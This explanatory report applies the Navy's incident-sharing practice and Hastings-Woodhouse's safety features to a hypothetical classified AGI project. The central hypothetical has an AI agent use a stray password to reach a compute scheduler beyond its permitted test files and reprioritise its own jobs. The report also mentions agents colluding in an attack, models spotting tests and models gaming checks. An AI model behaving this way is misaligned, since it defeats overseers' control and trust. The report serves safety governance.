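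The task force could affect how companies share information about incidents. Cybernews, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, says the task force will review how the government receives reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities." That wording suggests it is more likely to recommend better use of existing powers than a new legal duty to report. The review itself does not require companies to disclose anything.

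### The idea of a state AGI project

As of early October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force was a coordinating body, and Financial Express reports that it will not function as a research laboratory. Its name follows an executive order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Despite its name, the task force is not evidence that the United States has a classified AGI project, although a government could keep such a project secret.

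In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the United States could make such a project safer. She imagines that the government has brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control, but she does not argue that it should or say how likely this is. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

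She recommends seven safety features. The table adds who would learn from each of them that something had gone wrong.

| Feature | Main purpose | Who would learn of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report dangerous abilities and staff can dissent | Project leaders, a small group in the executive branch, auditors and risk analysts |
| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can briefly halt a training run | The same auditors and analysts, then the board |
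| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or refuse major steps | The board |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practice and another estimates the danger | The board, and perhaps Congress and the public |
| Geopolitics division | Officials track rivals and plan for crises | China, if the project pauses over a grave danger |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check compliance with treaties | Nobody directly; it shares technology, not incidents |
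| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI can speed up the project's own research | The board |

Under her strict reporting rules, technical teams would report about once a quarter, whenever the project increased its computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. For emergencies, she would adapt CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the usual delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

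A fast channel would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the responders who received the June alert traced it to the right test and still let the test continue. Hastings-Woodhouse would partly address this by letting a junior employee stop a training run without first persuading a manager. The employee would have to justify the pause to the auditors and risk analysts within about an hour, and only the board could decide on a long pause. She accepts that someone might abuse this power to sabotage the project, but thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses limits the damage.

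Several of these ideas resemble Navy practice. A dissenting engineer at NR writes an objection that goes to the director. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method, in which the case goes to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. Someone else could present the objection to keep its author anonymous. This method protects a junior employee better than NR's does, though a panel will know less about the work than the engineers who do it.

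Her board takes its membership rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but unlike that board, it could refuse permission as well as advise. Technical teams would have to argue that it was safe to continue at four points: before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. The board would need more than a simple majority to let them proceed. This is closer to SUBSAFE's certification than to NR's single chain of command.

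Hastings-Woodhouse also borrows from Toyota's factories and airline cockpits, but she does not discuss NR or SUBSAFE. Their experience with sharing lessons could have helped her, because that is where her plan is weakest. She explains carefully how bad news would reach the top of the project, but none of her seven features is a routine for telling other developers what was learned from an incident.

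The closest thing to one is the audit. If the project came under the Defense Department, the department's inspector general could examine it, and the law already requires the secretary to send that office's findings to Congress twice a year. The department must make them public within 60 days, except for material that would threaten national security. But a failure early in a six-month period might not become public for eight months. The reports are also meant to help Congress oversee a department, so engineers elsewhere might find little they could use.

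Under the plan, if the project paused because of a catastrophic danger and its board found the concern credible, the United States would tell China, ideally with evidence China could verify, and seek a treaty. A rival government could therefore learn about the danger before American companies did. This would happen only in an extreme case. Small failures, the equivalent of NR's blown fuses, would stay inside the project.

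Her plan for a verification team could help with this. The team would work outside the core project with less strict security clearances, because its technology is less sensitive than the AI models. Its members could therefore collaborate with foreign researchers, much as American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions in 1988. She does not suggest a similar team for incident lessons.

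The omission may follow from her scenario. She notes that the government might use its emergency powers over industry to stop anyone else in the country from training the most advanced models, which would leave no American competitor to warn. But hospitals, banks and software companies would still be running older AI agents, and a company like Hugging Face could still be the victim of a new one. NR had no American competitor either, yet its lessons helped people who launched shuttles and dismantled nuclear weapons.

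## Applying the Navy's method to a classified AGI project

The plan by Hastings-Woodhouse lacks a routine for passing lessons to people outside a secret AGI project. The Navy had one with NASA in 2003: a NASA team held classified discussions with NR, wrote an unclassified report, and had NR confirm the facts in it. Deciding what to do with each finding from a single incident is one way to see how much of that routine would carry over. The incident below is hypothetical, and the sorting of its findings is this report's own analysis, not a procedure the Navy has published.

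### An agent exceeds its authority

Suppose the project gives an AI agent the routine job of speeding up a slow set of software tests. The agent is allowed to edit only the test files. It finds an old password in a log, uses it to enter the system that allocates computing time, and moves its own jobs to the front of the queue. A monitoring program raises an alert within minutes, but the engineer on night duty assumes that a colleague is making the changes. Nine hours later, another engineer wonders why her jobs are late, finds the agent and stops it. The project has lost a night's work, but nothing has left its network.

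NR would want a written report even though the damage was small. Staff would meet quickly to establish the facts, then look for causes under NR's four headings. In this case they find something under each:

- Procedures: the task order told the agent what to do but did not list the systems it had to leave alone. The alert instructions did not say who could stop an agent at night.
- Material: a commercial access-control program kept the old password valid after staff had replaced it. This is roughly the software equivalent of a worn part.
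- Personnel: the night engineer had practiced responding to human intruders, but never to one of the project's own agents.
- Design: developers had recently changed the model's training to make it better at long tasks, and the new version tended to treat a block as one more problem to solve.

The investigators also learn that managers had cut the night shift from two engineers to one because of a deadline. NR's list has no heading for that, so a project that borrowed the list should add management as a fifth cause.

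### Who could receive each finding

The project can handle each finding in one of four ways. It can publish the finding in a public report. It can use limited distribution, sending the finding to developers and companies that run similar systems and agree not to pass it on. It can hold a cleared discussion, in which a few outsiders with security clearances hear classified details. Or it can withhold the finding.

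| Finding | Cause | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| The task order did not list forbidden systems | Procedures | Public report |
| The instructions did not say who could stop an agent | Procedures | Public report |
| The night engineer mistook the agent for a colleague | Personnel | Public report, without a name or date |
| Managers had cut the night shift | Management (added) | Public report |
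| The access-control program kept an old password valid | Material | The vendor at once, then limited distribution, then the public after a repair |
| The agent's exact route through the network | Material | Cleared discussion |
| The agent treated a block as a problem to solve | Design | Public report |
| A test that detects this habit in other models | Design | Limited distribution |
| The change in training that seems to have caused it | Design | Cleared discussion |
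| The full training method and the model itself | Design | Withheld |

The public report could be short. It would explain that an agent used a password nobody had given it, that an engineer mistook the agent for a colleague, and that the agent ran for nine hours because the instructions did not name anyone who could stop it. It would add that the project now gives each agent a list of systems it may not use and lets whoever is on duty shut an agent down. A bank that runs much older agents could act on all of this without knowing anything about the project's model.

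The password fault is more urgent because other customers of the same vendor may have it too. A warning about a product is useful to every buyer and reveals little about what any of them is building. NASA and the Navy signed an agreement to exchange vendor and supplier information, the first of several they planned, according to SpaceNews.

Even harmless findings can reveal sensitive information if the report is too precise. For example, a rival could estimate the size of the project from the number of agents running that night and the computing time they used. The project could adapt the Navy's three-part test for NNPI and remove any sentence that links a particular model, a listed part of its design or training, and a figure or operating condition. The report could keep the nine hours, since they describe how slowly people reacted, but it would have to omit the amount of training the model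 received.

Leaving out the engineer's name won't protect her from her colleagues, who will know who was on duty. Portsmouth dealt with this by promising not to discipline workers for what a critique found. An AGI project would need the same promise, or the next engineer might not admit to ignoring an alert.

### Why design is the hardest cause to share

The Navy's test works for reactors partly because so much of what is secret is specific detail. Textbooks explain how a reactor works but don't give the dimensions of a submarine's core, so the Navy can sometimes release a finding about design by leaving out the figures. For example, an engineer elsewhere could act on Sullivan's account of ice in Thresher's air system without knowing the pressure.

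NR did something similar with its safety analyses. NASA reported that the analyses examine many scenarios in two broad groups, those where the reactor produces too much power and those where it gets too little cooling. The analyses themselves are in classified reports. Naming the two groups revealed no secrets, because any reactor engineer would have expected them.

In AI, the valuable secret may be a general idea that fits in one sentence. In the example, the developers changed how they rewarded the model for long tasks, and the agent began to work around blocks. The useful warning to another developer is to avoid that change or add a safeguard. But the change also made the model better at long tasks, so a competitor would learn about a method worth trying, even if the project removed every number from the warning.

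The remedy could be just as revealing. If the project finds a way to train agents to stay within their authority, it can also trust them to work longer without supervision. A rival would want the method because it makes agents both safer and more useful. The safety lesson and the capability lesson may then be the same, in which case an editor could not remove one and share the other.

How often this would happen is unknown, and it probably depends on the incident. Other developers at least learned which trait to watch for when OpenAI disclosed that it had trained its main model to be persistent. The table therefore splits the design finding into four rows. A description of the agent's behavior is fairly safe to publish, and the risk grows as the account gets closer to the training method.

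The test for the habit is a borderline case. Another company could run it on its own model without learning how the project trains its models, but it might also train its model to pass the test without removing the habit. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can reinforce bad behavior, and that some models can tell when someone is testing them. Limiting distribution would keep the test useful for longer, though the project would still have to replace it occasionally.

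The project may also be wrong about the cause, or not know it. A shipyard can take apart a seized pump and look at the bearing, but developers often can't tell which part of a model's training produced a habit. In that case, the report should say the cause is unknown. The Navy fixed many problems after Thresher without settling what had failed first. Other developers could likewise add closed-system lists and night staff while the project is still studying its model.

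### Rules for releasing a lesson

The example suggests six rules. The Navy used three of them with NASA in 2003, and the others are additions.

| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| A cleared team from the receiving body hears the secret details | Navy practice |
| The program signs off on facts only | Navy practice |
| The recipient owns the recommendations | Navy practice |
| The report has a deadline | Addition; Navy shipyards had deadlines for reports to one another |
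| Someone outside the program later reviews what it withheld | Addition |
| The team states whether the cuts affect its conclusions | Addition, from METR's 2026 review |

**The cleared team.** NASA sent people who knew its problems, so they could tell which parts of NR's practice might be useful. An AGI project has no single obvious recipient for its safety lessons. The government could choose a body that works with both AI developers and the companies that use their products. Hastings-Woodhouse lists several sources of experts for her project's board, including METR, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office. These sources could also supply people for this team.

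NASA acknowledged that it is difficult to find people who are both knowledgeable and independent. It would be harder for a secret project, which might already have hired many of the best-informed people from the AI companies. Rotating the members would help a little, since they could bring recent knowledge from outside and would be less likely to adopt the project's point of view.

The team should also join the investigation at the start, because if it is only briefed afterwards, the program will already have decided which records matter. METR, for example, had to work out after the fact which of OpenAI's transcripts were missing. In July 2003 NASA reported plans for agreements with the Navy under which each would take part in the other's reviews and engineering investigations.

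Three people signed the 2003 volume: NASA's team leader, NR's Storm Kauffman and a deputy director from the SUBSAFE office. Their signatures covered only the facts and comparisons, so NR could correct a mistake about its procedures but had no formal say in NASA's suggestions.

An AGI project would need to check the draft for secrets as well as factual errors. It could misuse either check, by classifying an embarrassing detail or by calling an unwelcome judgment a factual error. NR's practice of putting dissent in writing offers a partial remedy. If the team and the project disagree about a fact, the report could give both versions. If they disagree about whether to cut something, someone outside the project could decide.

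**Recommendations.** The recipient knows its own staff, budget and hazards better than the project does. In the example, the project could explain that one engineer was too few for its night shift, but a hospital would have to decide how many people should watch its own agents. A recipient that owns its recommendations may still fail to act on them, as NASA's mixed results after Columbia show, but ownership makes clear who is responsible for that failure.

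The project could warn the vendor within 24 hours and send out the limited-distribution report within ten days, matching Portsmouth's limits for sending other shipyards a warning and a full account. The public report could follow within 60 days, the limit that Hastings-Woodhouse cites for inspector general reports. If the project missed that deadline, the team could announce that an incident had occurred and that the report was late.

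A deadline can mean that a report is thin or reveals a flaw before anyone has fixed it. The team could therefore grant one extension if a flaw is still unfixed, but none because the findings are awkward.

Each withheld finding should be reviewed again after a set period, perhaps two years. AI methods may stop being worth keeping secret sooner than submarine designs, since a company may discover the same method or publish it. Someone outside the project should do the review. The Navy reviewed its own Thresher files and released them only after a judge ordered it to.

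Current law might not protect staff who report that the project has hidden a safety lesson. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the protection for contractors covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A near miss that only lost a night of computing time would be unlikely to qualify. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover more near misses, because staff would not have to prove that the next one would be serious.

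METR told readers that OpenAI's cuts had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In the example, an honest team would have to say that the public report leaves out a probable cause, related to design, that other developers would want to know. That would frustrate readers, but it would keep them from assuming that better passwords had solved the whole problem.

### How far the comparison holds

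NR reported that it had never had a reactor accident, so it mostly gave NASA a description of how it worked. Its smaller incidents remained largely undisclosed, even after GAO had read many of the reports on them. An AGI project that copied NR too closely would publish its rules without disclosing its incidents.

SUBSAFE is a better precedent for disclosing incidents, because the Navy publicly described a specific failure and what it changed afterwards. But the Navy could hardly have kept the loss of Thresher secret. Its record is good evidence that a secret program can share safety practices, but much weaker evidence that one will volunteer its failures. The deadline and the cleared team are meant to make up for that weakness, though nobody has tried them on a project like this one.

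A naval reactor is designed to fail slowly, but an AI system might fail quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the possibility, which she calls speculative, that an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Reporting rules would not help in that case, but they could help with smaller failures that might come first. The risk of a fast failure is a good reason to send warnings about the smaller ones within a day.

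NR also had far more time to learn, and a lesson from one ship could be useful on others for decades. An AI project could run thousands of agents in a day and collect reports quickly, but it would keep replacing its models. The project might retire a model before a reviewer cleared a lesson about that model's behavior. Lessons about passwords and night shifts should last longer, and they are also the easiest to release.

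NASA's account of NR has a gap on software, the subject an AI developer would want help with. NASA had left it for later talks, which were to cover design methods, quality control, and mechanical overrides and backups. The Navy's best public guidance on software may be SUBSAFE's rule that it must not be able to take control of a submarine away from its crew. This is a good rule for an AI project too, but it is much harder to enforce when the software can look for ways around it.

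**Rivals.** NASA did not compete with the Navy, and nobody gained a military advantage by learning how Naval Reactors approves a letter. A public report about an AGI project, however, would reach Chinese developers on the same day as American ones. Much of it would help Chinese developers avoid accidents, which would be good for everyone nearby, but having fewer accidents might also help those developers progress faster.

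The incident itself could reveal how capable the agent was. A rival government might read the report, conclude that it was far behind, and cut its own safety work. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed that project's lack of caution largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. To reduce this risk, the AGI project could describe only actions that commercial agents have already taken. The incident in the example would easily meet this condition, since OpenAI's agents did worse in July 2026. A report about an agent that did something new would be much harder to release, even though other developers might need it more.

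If the project had no American competitor, its domestic audience would be companies that use AI, and they would mostly need its findings about procedures, people and faulty products.

**Trust.** The exchange between NASA and the Navy was voluntary. Bowman addressed the NASA team in person at its first meeting with NR in October 2002. In January the Navy's people visited Kennedy Space Center, where they saw the shuttle Columbia up close. The teams paused the work after Columbia was lost and resumed it in mid-April. By then they knew one another, which probably made the classified talks in June easier.

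The head of an AGI project might have no such relationship with the receiving body, and might have strong reasons to avoid bad publicity. A law could require the project to admit the team and meet the deadline, but it could not make anyone speak frankly. The best arrangement is probably a legal duty to report, combined with regular visits between incidents so that project staff already know the investigators when something goes wrong.

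Readers of the 2003 volume could not check NR's description against NR's files, and readers of an AGI project's reports would have the same problem. The cleared team could partly address it by running METR's sampling test on the project's logs and publishing the result. Readers would still have to trust the team, but they would no longer depend entirely on the project's own account.

### Whether high-reliability engineering can work for AGI

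The release rules are based on the assumption that the project can learn from its failures and build safer systems. AI researchers disagree about how much older engineering fields can help with that. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's response to Joshua Achiam, whom Byrnes identifies as OpenAI's head of mission alignment.

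In posts from 2021 and 2022 that Byrnes quotes, Achiam argued that AI developers could achieve safety by adopting practices common in other engineering professions. He thought that people worried about AI catastrophe had made a very foolish mistake by rejecting those practices. He wanted developers to write a specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, that set out the behavior they expected in each area of use and how much error they would accept.

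Byrnes does not claim to be an expert in this kind of engineering, but from 2015 to 2021 he worked as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built equipment such as missile guidance systems. As he describes it, engineers start by working out exactly what a device must do and the conditions it will face. They learn in detail how it works so they can predict its performance. Then they run tests that produce many measurements rather than just a pass or fail, because a mismatch with the prediction may reveal something they have overlooked.

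He doubts that anyone could specify in advance the actions of an AGI that ran a company, because much of the AGI's value would come from doing things its makers had not imagined. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, for example, nobody could have written instructions for its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist.

Even if developers specified only what the system must not do, they would have to understand it well enough to know that it would obey, whether it followed the letter or the spirit of the rules. Byrnes thinks a clever AGI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it obeyed to the letter. If it could reliably follow the spirit of the rules, a long list would be unnecessary.

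Byrnes still thinks the engineering methods are the minimum for any system that has to work the first time in a new situation. His former colleagues built a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere, where they could not test it beforehand. The first AGIs able to seize lasting power would present a similar problem, with no second chance if they behaved badly. He suspects the specification would have to cover an AGI's motives instead of its individual actions, but says he does not know how to write such a specification.

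Some readers were more hopeful. One pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their models and extend them as the models improve. Another suggested first making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, which Byrnes compared to testing a car at low speed on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. A third proposed having many AI systems check one another, so that a few bad ones would do less harm. That might work if the systems failed independently, but METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages, and hundreds had joined the same attack.

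Another reader recommended Leveson's methods, in which engineers identify the dangerous states a system could enter and design controls to keep it out of them. SUBSAFE does something similar by focusing on flooding and recovery and leaving the rest of the submarine to others. For the agent in the example, the dangerous state might be "holding a password that nobody assigned to it," which a monitor could check for without predicting everything the agent might do. These methods would not protect against dangers the engineers had failed to list.

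Achiam's case is strongest for procedures, equipment and people. For example, a project can decide who may stop its model at night without completely understanding the model. Byrnes's objection applies mainly to design, where NR has an advantage that an AGI project would lack. NR writes its lessons into technical specifications and, according to NASA, relies mainly on analysis and testing to predict whether a system will meet its design requirements. If developers cannot specify how a model should behave, they have no comparable place to record what they have learned about it.

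Even the parts that can be copied take time. Raymond Arnold, who studied organizations with unusually good safety records to see what AI companies could learn from them, cited an Iowa health system with five hospitals that reported far fewer serious safety events after about eight years of changes to its management and culture. He was unsure exactly what the hospitals had counted and suspected that their graph exaggerated the improvement, but he treated eight years as a rough estimate of how long such a change might take. He knew people who expected AGI sooner than that, so he urged AI organizations to start right away.

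Arnold also noticed that hospitals and nuclear plants repeat much of their work and usually find out quickly when they have made a mistake. Researchers building a new kind of AI may have neither advantage. One of his readers warned that organizations that adopt unsuitable checklists may follow them only for show and get used to ignoring them.

NR's reliance on people who spend whole careers in the program suggests that Arnold's estimate may be optimistic. A government could write the six release rules into a project's charter on its first day, but there would be few reports to apply them to until people like the night engineer felt safe reporting their own mistakes.
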